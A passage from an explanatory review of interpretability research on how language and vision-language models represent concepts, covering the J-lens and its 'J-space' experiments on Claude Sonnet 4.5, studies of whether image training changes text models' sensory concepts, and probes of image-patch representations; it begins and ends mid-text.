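| Naming an item: target among the five likeliest outputs | 88% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Two-step question: target answer becomes the likeliest output | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The last column shows that most of the remainder's effect is indirect. Later layers can apparently use the remainder to restore the concept's word-tied activity, and the effect nearly disappears when the researchers prevent this.

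The first row partly results from how the lens works, since the lens selects directions by their effect on output words. The test also scaled all the changes to the same size. A component with 6–7% of a vector's variance has only about a quarter of the vector's length, so this scaling made it much stronger relative to the remainder than it normally is. The experiment shows which directions the model's answers are sensitive to, but not how much each part contributes at its usual strength.

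The reasoning result is less circular, because the swapped word is not the answer. Swapping the two concepts took effect earlier than swapping the two answers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. If the "spider" vector contained a trace of "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The model can also use one word vector to answer several kinds of question. Replacing the "France" vector with the "China" vector changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, 76 swaps produced the intended answer at normal strength and 101 did at double strength. At normal strength, nearly all the country swaps succeeded but none of the number swaps did. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or the representations it calculates with may not align with the vectors for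 number words.

### Suppressing the J-space

The researchers then removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every token, across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. The model still wrote fluently, and its scores barely changed when it answered multiple-choice questions, judged sentiment and grammaticality, or found answers in a passage.

Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero when the band of layers was widest. Performance on translation, summarization, sonnet writing, analogies and decoding a simple cipher fell well below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model whose J-space was intact. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the written steps replaced some of what it would otherwise have to hold in its activations.

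Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this experiment as deleting the J-space entirely, although it removed ten vectors and about 25 are typically active. The summary also lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that do not involve the J-space. After the removal, the model could still answer multiple-choice knowledge questions, but it did badly on TriviaQA, which asks factual questions without answer options. Producing a fact may therefore depend more on word-tied activity than recognising one does.

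### Using a property without its name

A model can also use a property whose name is absent from the J-space. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the same passage after two questions. One asked for the next word, and the other asked for a property of the text, such as when its events took place. When asked for the next word, the model correctly continued in the past tense, but "past" never appeared among the top ten words in the lens. It did appear while the model processed the passage after the question about time. The same happened with parts of speech and with British spelling, where the model correctly continued with "colour".

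A second experiment more directly separated a property from the word for it. The researchers showed the model a piece of JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was written in Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the lens, but a probe for Python code, with its J-space component removed, hardly changed. They found the same for tense, part of speech and capitalisation. Conversely, a sentence actually in the past tense raised the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed low in the lens's ranking. The model therefore has a representation of tense that is separate from the word for it.

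Counting gives a similar result. When the researchers told the model to count characters silently, the lens showed "forty" at the end of a 40-character line, along with nearby numbers such as 39 and 41. When the model only had to continue a passage with fixed-width lines, it broke lines at about the right place, but no number words appeared in the lens.

They then used the J-lens vectors to replace every number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties. The model still broke its lines in the same places, but its answer for the length of a line changed from "46" to "65", and its answer for the first letter of that number changed from "F" to "S". The results were similar across 11 passages. Sonnet 4.5 probably uses something like the curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku to break lines and puts the count into words only when a task requires it, but these experiments did not test for the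 curve.

Even when a word is present, the model may not use it for the task. When the model was given a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. After the researchers replaced it with "French", the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

### Why activity outside the J-space can still be linguistic

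Sonnet 4.5 represents tense and part of speech outside the J-space, and both are parts of language, so these measurements do not establish that at least 90% of the model's activity is non-linguistic. Many other features found there with a sparse autoencoder deal with the form of text, such as section headings and the first digit of a page range in a citation. These features are linguistic in origin, and some may be specific to one language. They are also discrete, so their format may be closer to that of language than the curve that represents the character count.

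The measurements cover only how much of the model's activity can be named in words, and they understate it because each J-lens vector corresponds to a single token, while many words consist of several. For example, when a question depended on photosynthesis, the closest token the lens could show was "phot".

To include longer words, the researchers built a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 words, Claude wrote passages that led up to the word without using it. The researchers averaged the model's activations at the end of these passages and calculated the direction that best distinguished that average from the averages for other words. This lens found "photosynthesis". When the researchers used it to replace "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven", the model changed its answer about the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the vectors for the first fragments of the names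 did not change the answer this way. Adding vectors for longer words and phrases can only enlarge the J-space, so the 10% limit applies only to one vocabulary and one method.

Variance is also a poor measure of importance. It reflects how much activations differ along a direction, but a large difference may have little effect on later layers. The blocks of neurons in the middle of the network amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. The small word-tied component can therefore have a large effect, as it did in the swaps. The other 90% or more still supports fluent writing and several other abilities when the strongest J-lens vectors are removed.

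The lack of readable words in the first third of the network could be a failure of the lens, which has to approximate the effect of many later layers with a single matrix. The researchers leave this open. Some of the clearest candidates for non-linguistic format may be in these early layers, since the count in Claude 3.5 Haiku forms in the first two layers. However, an unreadable activation is not evidence of any particular format.

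### Pictures and words as output

One of the paper's examples applies the lens to "an image of a face" drawn in ASCII art, which Sonnet 4.5 receives as text tokens and has to interpret from their arrangement. The lens output identified the face in a coherent series of words, while the logit lens output was mostly noise. This shows that the model can name a spatial pattern, but not how it represents the pattern before naming it. Sonnet 4.5 also accepts images, but the paper reports no test with photographs.

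Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that word-tied directions matter so much because a language model can act only by producing tokens. Intermediate results in a format close to the vocabulary are easy to convert into output. They predict that a language model that can also generate images might develop a visual component in its shared workspace. If so, the dominance of words would depend on what a model outputs as well as what it learned from. They also suggest that the input may be responsible, since it is also mostly text. Their experiments do not separate the two explanations.

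### Objections and replication

The "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory of consciousness. On this theory, most processing in the brain happens in separate specialised systems, and information becomes conscious when a shared workspace makes it available to all of them. Anthropic invited experts to comment, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory's neural version. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the result a landmark but identify several differences from the brain. The J-space has no dedicated units, since the same neurons also carry other information. Information also passes through a transformer's layers only once for each token, instead of circulating as it does in the brain.

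They also object that 25 active concepts is a lot compared with the three or four items people can hold in working memory. They add that some of those concepts may be redundant, because several words can describe one object or scene. Later experiments support this. After the model read only the word "shark", the lens showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". When it read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at a time across all layers, and one or two in any single layer.

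This matters for whether representations can be named, as well as for capacity. A cluster of sea words could come from several word-like representations active together, or from one broader representation that no single word describes. The J-lens would produce much the same list in both cases.

Dehaene and Naccache's remaining objection concerns how information enters the workspace. In the brain, a stimulus near the threshold of awareness either sets off widespread activity or fades, and they wanted evidence of a similarly abrupt switch in the model. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues then gave the model artificial blends of two country names. In the early layers, activations followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, they usually settled close to the activations for one country or the other. The researchers could see this switch without the J-lens,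 so the lens did not create it.

Dehaene and Naccache suggest that such concentrated activity might come from a continuous system that emulates discrete symbols, as they believe the human brain does for language and mathematics. As in Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers can replace one concept without changing the rest. The new swaps are also some evidence of another property on Quilty-Dunn and colleagues' list, because different kinds of reasoning can use the same concept. But the blending experiment began with names, which are already discrete, and the lens divides activity by word even if the model doesn't.

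The lens also gives only an unordered list. It might show "Ann", "taught" and "Bob" whether Ann taught Bob or Bob taught Ann. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that the model may organise these concepts by role in ways the lens cannot detect. This is the main gap in the evidence for a language-like format.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects the invited responses to the findings, including one by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He replicated some of the results on an open-weight model, so at least those are not unique to Claude. Anthropic has also released its code, and the website Neuronpedia lets anyone try the lens on open models.

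### Describing activations in sentences

Other tools describe an activation in whole sentences. LatentQA and activation oracles use a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder uses two models, one that describes an activation in text and one that tries to rebuild the activation from the description. These tools can express relations that a list of single words cannot, but they can also produce claims that the activation doesn't support. The model that writes the text is itself a language model and may fill gaps with plausible content. An autoencoder's two models are trained together, so they can come to rely on descriptions that are untrue but help rebuild the activation.

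Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tried to limit this problem with an "oracle lens". They trained a model to convert any phrase into a vector like those of the template lens, then froze it so that it couldn't adapt to false descriptions. They then trained a second model, the oracle, to propose phrases whose vectors, summed with positive weights, came as close as possible to a given activation.

In Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases explained an average of 31% of the variance, after rescaling to give every direction equal weight. This also suggests that the share of activity that can be put into words depends on the tool, although the figure is not directly comparable with the 10% for single tokens in Sonnet 4.5. When Haiku processed a function containing an error, the oracle produced "delete keys while iterating", which describes the mistake more precisely than separate words could.

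Such descriptions can be hard to check, as an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 shows. A user wrote in English, late at night, about drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, and Claude replied in Russian. According to a natural-language autoencoder, the model represented the user as Russian before it reached the word "vodka". The J-lens showed no Russian-related words at those early positions. Either the J-lens missed a real representation or the autoencoder's description was wrong. The benchmark could not show which, because it treated the autoencoder's findings as correct. Researchers could instead remove the supposed representation before "vodka" and see whether Claude still replied in Russian.

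An accurate description in words doesn't make an activation linguistic in format, just as a caption doesn't turn a photograph into language. Suppose a video model stores direction of motion as a point on a circle. With enough training, a decoder could describe one of these points as "moving up and slightly to the left", but the model would still store a point on a circle, and it need not connect that point to any word.

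If a representation counts as nameable whenever some tool can recover words from it, a decoder of this kind could make almost any representation nameable. The J-lens is a stricter test because it follows the model's own route from activation to output, without a separate model that learns to translate. Rebuilding the activation from a sentence is also a stricter test than describing it, because it shows how much information the sentence preserves. But a second model could learn to turn the words "37 degrees" back into the right point on the circle, so even perfect rebuilding would not show whether the original representation was linguistic.

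## What training on images adds to a text model's concepts

Many language models now learn from images as well as text, so their concept of a flower comes partly from pictures of flowers. The pictures may not change the concept much, because text already describes a good deal of what a flower looks like. Researchers have tested this by comparing how closely text-only and image-trained models match human judgements and, more directly, by comparing the same model before and after it learned from images.

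### Rating a flower

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares four models' ratings of words with people's ratings. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were also trained on images. The human ratings came from two surveys, the Glasgow Norms (829 people) and the Lancaster Norms (3,500 people), which have 4,442 words in common.

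The survey has 18 questions, or dimensions. For "flower", they include how exciting or calming the word is, how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and how much they experience it through movements of the torso. Seven dimensions, such as how pleasant something is or how easy it is to imagine, name no particular sense or movement. Six concern the senses, including sensations inside the body, and five concern movements of different body parts. When the models replied that they had no body, the researchers asked instead how much "human beings" experience each thing.

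For each dimension, Xu and colleagues ranked the words by human ratings and again by the model's ratings, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The table shows some results for OpenAI's models. The last three rows come from an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023).

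| Dimension | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Excitement | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Feeling of control | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Concreteness | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Ease of imagining | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Vision | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Foot or leg movement | 0.38 | 0.58 |

A text-only model can learn that flowers are pleasant from the words that appear near "flower". It has more difficulty learning from those words how strongly people experience a flower through smell or touch, and Xu and colleagues suggest that writers describe movement even less often.

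Because people disagree with each other, the researchers compared how well each model agreed with individual people to how well those people agreed among themselves. They counted each model on each dimension as one case. The model's agreement was not clearly lower in 16 of 28 cases for the non-sensory dimensions, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. Those six sensory and movement cases were all from GPT-4, and they included vision and touch but not smell.

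Xu and colleagues also treated each word's ratings as a point in space and compared the distances between words. People may rate both pasta and roses as strong-smelling, but pasta is closer to noodles when the other senses are included. By this measure, OpenAI's models did only slightly worse on the senses than on the non-sensory dimensions, and much worse on movement. Google's models did about equally badly on the senses and movement, so the evidence that movement is hardest comes mainly from OpenAI's models.

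### Whether images explain the improvement

GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on dimensions closely related to vision. Xu and colleagues measured this relation by correlating people's visual ratings with their ratings on every other dimension. The correlation was 0.69 for ease of imagining and 0.01 for taste. Its strength explained 70% of the variation in how much GPT-4 improved over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in how much Gemini improved over PaLM. Agreement with people hardly changed for pleasantness, excitement and feeling of control, but GPT-3.5 already agreed with people on these as well as people agreed with each other.

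The study also contains evidence against this explanation. On taste, GPT-3.5's agreement with individuals was 2.79 standard deviations below the agreement between people, while GPT-4's was only 0.05 below. GPT-4 is unlikely to have learned so much about taste from pictures. It also differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways, many of which OpenAI has not disclosed. DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4 in a supplementary test.

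Learning from images also doesn't guarantee good ratings. GPT-4o-mini accepts images, but in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of −0.08 between its visual ratings and people's. After they trained it further on human ratings, without pictures, the correlation between its arrangement of English words and the human one rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings raised this correlation to 0.577, as one would expect if the languages share concepts inside the model. Training on sensory questions and answers helped much less, so a low score may partly reflect trouble with the rating task.

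More recent models still describe concepts differently from people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) had 21 models list properties of abstract concepts, and their answers differed greatly and consistently from people's in how much they drew on bodily and emotional experience. Yet sparse autoencoders revealed features related to such experience inside Google's Gemma models. A model's description of a concept can therefore leave out some of what the model represents about it.

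### A choice among three objects

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) inferred the properties of objects from choices. In rating studies, by contrast, researchers decide in advance which properties to ask about. People and models picked the odd one out from sets of three objects. The 1,854 objects make 1.06 billion possible trios, of which the researchers used about 4.7 million. People and Gemini Pro Vision chose among photographs, while GPT-3.5 chose among names with short definitions.

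To turn the choices into an embedding, the method gives each object a vector x of numbers that are zero or positive. Two objects count as similar if both have high values in the same places, which makes the product of their vectors large. The probability that i and j belong together, with k as the odd one out, is

p = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)]

The vectors start with 100 random values each. An algorithm then adjusts them to make this quantity as small as possible:

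−Σ log p(actual choice) + λ Σ |x|

The first term shrinks as the vectors predict the choices better. The second penalises large values, so each object ends up with only a few values that matter. The researchers then look at the objects with the highest values on a dimension and give the dimension a name, such as "food-related".

Suppose the vectors had only two dimensions, "plant" and "red", with a red rose at (2, 1), a fern at (2, 0) and a fire engine at (0, 2). The dot products are 4 for the rose and fern, 2 for the rose and fire engine, and 0 for the fern and fire engine. The fire engine then has an 87% chance of being the odd one out, and the fern has a 12% chance. Without the "red" dimension, the fern's chance falls below 2%. Enough of these choices can show whether a person or model uses colour to judge similarity, even though nobody asks about colour.

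Du and colleagues chose 66 dimensions for each model's final vectors to match an earlier study of people, so the equal number isn't a finding. The vectors predicted 56.7% of GPT-3.5's choices on new trios, 63.4% of Gemini's and 64.1% of people's, where guessing would give 33.3%. Because people and models don't always repeat their own choices, even a perfect method could have reached only 65% to 74%.

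Thirty-one of GPT-3.5's 66 dimensions correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension, compared with 42 of Gemini's. All three sets included dimensions for animals, food and technology. GPT-3.5 had none for colour or shape. Gemini had some for roundness and for dense groups of small things, but none for red or black, which the human set includes. Even if a text-only model learns that red is closer to orange than to blue, as Sutskever argued, it may not use colour to decide which objects are alike. GPT-3.5's vectors were slightly better than Gemini's for sorting objects into categories such as tools and furniture, with 83.4% correct against 78.3%.

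GPT-3.5's lack of colour dimensions may be due more to the test questions than to its training. It was given definitions, and a definition of "rose" covers roses of any colour, while Gemini was given photographs, which show particular objects. Du and colleagues report that the language model's choices came closer to people's when it was given descriptions of the actual photographs. Their main comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of Gemini's training on images from the effect of seeing photographs during the test.

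### The match with brain activity

Du and colleagues also compared the vectors with brain scans of four people looking at photographs of natural scenes. They calculated how similar the scenes were in the vectors and in the brain activity. GPT-3.5's vectors matched the brain data about 60% as well as the human vectors did, and Gemini's about 85% as well. When they used the vectors to predict activity at each point in the brain, GPT-3.5's performed 90% as well as the human vectors, and Gemini's nearly equalled the human vectors. The match was strong in regions that respond to faces, bodies and places.

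But nobody had made odd-one-out choices about these scenes, so the researchers used CLIP, a model trained to match photographs with captions, to estimate each scene's position on the 66 dimensions. GPT-3.5's score therefore depends partly on what CLIP detected in the pictures. A match with brain activity is also weak evidence of visual learning, since *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports close alignment for concepts that models learned from text alone.

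Neither the choices nor the brain data show what format the concepts have. The method imposes separate dimensions, just as a sparse autoencoder imposes separate features. The choices also reflect activations only indirectly. In the text-only Llama 3.1, the similarities that Du and colleagues inferred from the model's choices correlated at only 0.55 with the similarities between its activations.

### The same model before and after images

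Many vision-language models, including those Han and colleagues trained, start as text-only models and learn from images later. Testing a model on the same text before and after image training avoids many of the differences that complicate the comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined six such pairs. In the first test, a model is correct if its vector for a word such as "small" is closer to its vector for "little" than to its vector for "big". This is hard to learn from text because opposites appear in similar sentences. Image training changed the accuracy of four models by less than one percentage point. An older model, BERT, scored 72.2%, while VisualBERT, its image-trained counterpart, scored 64.2%.

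CLIP scored highest on visual words, at 75.4%, but only 65.1% on words for the other senses. Unlike the vision-language models, CLIP learns from images and captions from the start, which may explain its advantage on visual words. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from a single model with a different design.

Yang and colleagues also wrote 1,400 questions about the senses, such as whether your elbows are higher or lower than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. In all four pairs of models they compared, the version trained on images scored higher, but by an average of only 2.3 points. The best model overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%, compared with 86% for people. That model dates from 2024, and newer ones may do considerably better.

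*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer benefit in how models use categories. Models read descriptions of scenes and answered questions that required knowing, for example, that a dog is an animal. A model got credit only if it also correctly answered four versions of the question about unrelated things. In six of seven pairs of models, the image-trained one did better, although the test contained no pictures. Most of these models did little better than chance without the scene descriptions, so they had not simply memorised the answers.

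Image training did not seem to add knowledge of the categories themselves. On direct questions, such as whether a cat is an animal, the two models in most pairs did about equally well. The arrangement of word vectors in the output layer was also nearly the same, with a correlation of at least 0.95 between the models in each pair. The models did differ in how they represented whole questions that contained related categories. Qin and colleagues conclude that image training helps a model apply the category knowledge it already has.

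Even these pairs differ in more than images, because the additional training also includes text, such as captions and questions. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) points out that any further training shifts a model's representations, with or without images. According to *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026), some small models trained on images and captions lost language ability because captions are a poor sample of language, and such models have mostly failed to beat the standard models they competed against.

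Qin and colleagues have preliminary evidence that the pictures themselves helped, since image-trained models did especially well with categories whose members look alike. A stronger test would be to train another copy of the same language model on the same captions and questions, but without the pictures.

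## Image patches inside vision-language models

Training language models on images only modestly changed how they answered questions in text. The vectors that feed a photograph into such a model are more likely to contain something non-linguistic. Many of them are close to the vectors for words that fit the image, but they also hold visual detail that never reaches the model's answer.

### How an image becomes tokens

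Most vision-language models consist of an image encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder cuts the picture into small squares, or patches. One version of CLIP, for example, cuts an image of 336 × 336 pixels into squares of 14 × 14, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches. The encoder computes a vector for each patch, and its attention layers pass information between patches, so the vector for a piece of sky can also reflect the aeroplane next to it.

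The projector converts each vector to the width that the language model uses. This version of CLIP produces vectors of 1,024 numbers, while a language model with 8 billion parameters may use 4,096. The projector can be a single 4,096 × 1,024 matrix or a small neural network. If p stands for a projected patch and e for the vector of a text token, the language model receives

[p₁, p₂, …, p₅₇₆, e₁, e₂, …, eₙ]

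and its layers process the whole sequence in the same way. To train the projector, engineers give the model pictures with captions and adjust the projector so that the captions become more probable. They can leave the encoder and the language model unchanged, although many go on to train those as well.

A patch vector can fall anywhere in the embedding space, whereas a text token starts as one of a fixed set of vectors, one per vocabulary entry. Some newer models also generate continuous vectors like these as "visual thoughts" before they answer. The image usually comes before the question, and a token can attend only to earlier tokens, so the patch vectors are the same whatever the user asks.

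Whether the patch representations have a linguistic origin depends partly on the encoder. SigLIP and CLIP learned by matching images with captions, while DINOv2, an encoder from Meta, learned from images alone. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI reported "multimodal neurons" in CLIP, including one that responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and pictures of the written word "spider". The link between pictures and writing also made CLIP easy to fool. For example, it classified an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod.

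A second kind of model trains on text and images from the start. Meta's Chameleon and Emu3, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, replace each region of an image with the closest code in a codebook. They learn to predict the next token, either a word piece or an image code, so they can generate images as well as text. The codes are discrete, like words, but they describe local appearance rather than what the image shows.

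### Comparing a patch with words in context

In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) asked why a language model can use image vectors after so little adjustment. They paired three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B) with three encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2) and trained only a projector for each of the nine pairs. They also examined six ready-made vision-language models.

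Researchers already had two simple ways to read a patch as words. The embedding lens finds the vector in the language model's input vocabulary that is closest to the patch's vector, and the logit lens scores the patch with the output layer. Both compare the patch with isolated word pieces.

LatentLens compares it with words in sentences. The researchers ran nearly 3 million short descriptions of image regions through the language model and stored vectors for the words at eight layers. In "stone tower with gold clocks", the vector for "clocks" also reflects the tower and the gold, because attention has mixed in the earlier words. For a patch vector h and a stored vector r, the method computes the cosine similarity

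cos(h, r) = h·r / (|h| |r|)

and lists the five closest words with their phrases. The stored vectors can come from any of the eight layers, whichever layer the patch comes from.

GPT-5 then judged whether at least one of the five words fitted the patch and its immediate surroundings. The share of readable patches averaged 68% with LatentLens across all 15 models and their layers, compared with 32% with the embedding lens and 24% with the logit lens.

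The gap comes largely from a mismatch between layers. When patches enter the language model, they most resemble text vectors from its middle layers, often layer 8 or 16. By layer 4, text tokens' similarity to their starting vectors has often fallen below 0.4, while patches often stay above 0.8 well into the middle layers. The input vocabulary is therefore a poor match for patches even at the first layer, and the output vocabulary suits only the last layers. In the models built on OLMo, the logit lens made fewer than 25% of patches readable in the lower layers but 60–80% near the end. The tuned lens, which adds learned corrections, did worse than the logit lens on three of the four pairs tested.

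The logit lens also returns the model's prediction for the next word, which may not describe the patch. For a picture containing the written word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "potato".

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, different languages share the most features in the middle layers. If the same is true of these smaller models, patches enter the language model in a form closer to the concepts it shares across languages than to the words of any one language.

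### How far to trust the scores

Krojer and colleagues checked GPT-5's judgements by labelling 1,020 cases themselves, without outside annotators. Their labels matched GPT-5's in 84.4% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The standard is lenient because only one word in five has to fit, and that word may name an associated idea or something elsewhere in the picture. Leniency alone does not produce high scores, since a projector scored only about 12% after 100 steps of training. But another model trained only to say whether an object was at the top or bottom of an image scored about 38%, mostly through generic words such as "background" and "upper". A score of 68% therefore overstates the share of patches with an informative description.

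The average also combines very different results across models. LatentLens made 86% of patches readable in Molmo-7B and 78% in Molmo-72B, but only 33–35% in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. The last two are among the three largest models in the study, and the researchers do not know why these models scored so low.

### What a nearest phrase shows

Most of the evidence suggests that the projector only places an image patch in a suitable region of the embedding space, rather than turning it into something like a word. The patch's nearest phrase fits either reading, because every vector has a nearest neighbour.

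DINOv2 learned without text, yet its patches were about as readable as CLIP's, at 77% when paired with Llama-3, so the encoder doesn't need to be trained on language. Training on captions does seem necessary, because in the model that learned to answer "top" or "bottom", none of the five nearest words matched those found after caption training. When the researchers repeated the caption training from a different random start, only about half of the nearest words were the same, though the others were closely related.

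For CLIP with OLMo, a single-matrix projector did as well as a three-layer network. A matrix can rotate, stretch or drop directions, but it can't sort patches into categories that the encoder has not already separated. CLIP's arrangement of pictures must therefore already resemble the language model's arrangement of words, which is unsurprising because CLIP learned from captions. The same test with DINOv2 would be more informative, because its three-layer projector could have learned some of the categories from the captions used to train the projector.

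The matches are also loose. For one patch of a building, the closest stored phrase had a cosine similarity of 0.415, so the phrase's direction accounts for only about 17% (0.415²) of the patch vector's squared length. As with the J-space, the other 83% isn't necessarily non-linguistic. Patch vectors are also often 10 to 100 times as long as text vectors, a difference that cosine similarity ignores.

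Nouns made up 45–50% of the nearest words, colour words 3–6% and shape words less than 1%. This may be partly because the stored descriptions mostly name objects. Even so, a list of nouns leaves out much of what a patch could contain, such as the exact path of an edge.

A tool can find fitting words for the patches, so they are nameable in a weak sense. Their closeness to those words doesn't show that they have a language-like format, or that the model uses the closeness when it answers. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether it affects behaviour. One could test this by steering a patch with a text model's word vector.

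Readability is also a poor measure of how much of the picture a vector preserves. The DINOv2 models had patches just as readable as the other models', but wrote much worse captions, which averaged 4.4 out of 10 on an automatic quality score, compared with 6.8 for the others.

### Visual detail inside the language model

Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) measured this detail more directly in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, working mainly with LLaVA-OneVision 7B. They examined the value vectors of image tokens, which hold the content that attention heads copy from each patch. Text tokens receive all their information about the picture through these values.

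The researchers used the values for six visual tasks without asking the model to answer in words. To match the same point on two objects, such as the tip of an ear on two cats, they took the point's value vector in the first picture and looked for the most similar one in the second. To outline objects of a named class, they selected the patches whose values best matched a vector for the name. Only separating an object from its background needed a trained classifier.

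The table compares the projected vectors that enter the language model, the best value vectors inside it, and SigLIP before LLaVA's developers trained it further. Higher scores are better, but the measures differ between tasks.

| Task | Entering the language model | Best values inside it | Original SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating an object from its background | 24.2 | 26.2 | 27.3 |
| Outlining similar objects across several images | 58.4 | 61.6 | 62.0 |
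| Outlining objects of a named class | 51.1 | 54.6 | 59.1 |
| Outlining the object that a phrase describes | 59.6 | 64.8 | 61.7 |
| Matching points on two objects | 36.9 | 46.1 | 41.6 |
| Following an object through a video | 57.4 | 65.8 | 59.8 |

SigLIP's vectors became less useful on all six tasks after the further training and the projection, before they reached the language model. The language model's layers then made up for this loss on three tasks. The shortfalls on the other three were small, except for a substantial one of 4.5 points on named classes.

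The middle column favors the language model. The model has 28 layers with four sets of value vectors each, and the researchers report the best of these 112 sets for each task. This makes the shortfalls more convincing and the gains less so.

For the outlining tasks, the values improved through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and then worsened sharply. Liu and colleagues suggest that the later layers shift to producing text.

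A grid of patches that each stand for "cow" or "grass" would be enough to outline a cow, but matching points requires finer distinctions within an object, and many of the points have no common name. The values are therefore good candidates for visual content that goes beyond a list of words. They are also map-like, since neighbouring tokens stand for neighbouring parts of the picture, but the encoder's design imposes this layout, so the model did not have to learn it.

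Text placed before the image can still change the visual values. The researchers used the values to outline objects of named classes in night-time pictures of highways. A sentence that gave the correct time and setting raised the score from 63.4 to 68.2, while one that described a city street by day lowered it to 62.1.

### Information the answer leaves out

Liu and colleagues also compared the values with the model's own answers. In one test, the model had to choose which of two pictures had the same art style as a third. It was right on 54% of 234 questions, barely better than guessing. Averaging each picture's value vectors and choosing the more similar picture was right on about 81%. On 33.3% of the questions, this method was right and the model was wrong. Some of these cases are luck, since a coin toss would also correct half of the model's errors, or 23% of the questions. Luck is a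 harder explanation to support for the overall difference between 81% and 54%. The model's activations contain a usable measure of stylistic similarity that its answers mostly don't reflect.

The gap was much smaller for matching points. The model answered 64% of 200 questions incorrectly, but the values were right in only a few of those cases, equal to 7.5% of all 200 questions. The amount of visual information that goes unused therefore depends strongly on the task.

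Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, tried to put limits on this share for simple questions, such as what colour a traffic light is. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about colours, materials and shapes in 6,074 photographs, and listed the possible answers in each question. When a model was wrong, they tested whether its patch vectors contained evidence for the right answer.

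Their probe applies the logit lens to the patches that cover the object and checks where the correct word stands among its competitors:

s = competing words ranked below the correct word / all competing words

If "red" outranks eight of ten other colours at a patch, the score s is 0.8. The probe averages s over the object's patches at each layer, and a simple classifier turns these averages into a decision. A second probe tests whether the model has located the object, and it worked best when it used attention. Together, the two probes scored 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So even where the logit lens's top words are nonsense, the order of "red" and "blue" further down the list can be informative.

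The probes found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. To allow for mistakes by the probes, the researchers added noise to the object in each picture, enough to weaken the evidence but not to hide the answer. They then calculated a lower bound on the share of errors in which the evidence was present:

lower bound = 1 − (errors without detected evidence / the same count after adding noise)

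For LLaVA, the probes found no evidence in 15.6% of errors. The published bound of 77.5% implies that this share rose to about 69% with noise, since 1 − 15.6/69.3 = 0.775. The bound for Qwen is 61.0%.

These bounds assume that when the evidence is truly absent, the probes fail to find it at least as often as they do in the noisy pictures. Nobody can check this directly, and it could be false if the probes respond to associations. For example, a patch that suggests "fire engine" may raise the rank of "red" even if the model has not represented the colour of that particular vehicle. Some of the errors may also be disagreements over labels, because the researchers counted beige and cream as white.

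Veikherman and colleagues also tested an intervention that increased the attention text tokens pay to the object's patches, about sevenfold before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probes had found evidence and 12% of those where they had not. The difference suggests that the probes detect something the model can use. But about three-quarters of the errors with evidence remained, so increasing attention to the object's patches is usually not enough to correct an error. The intervention also made about 5% of previously correct answers wrong.

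The main probe works through vocabulary words, so it finds only visual information that can already be named. When a model wrongly answers a question about colour, material or shape, its image patches often already favour the right word, so the error in those cases does not come from failing to put the picture into words.

### Where image information crosses into text

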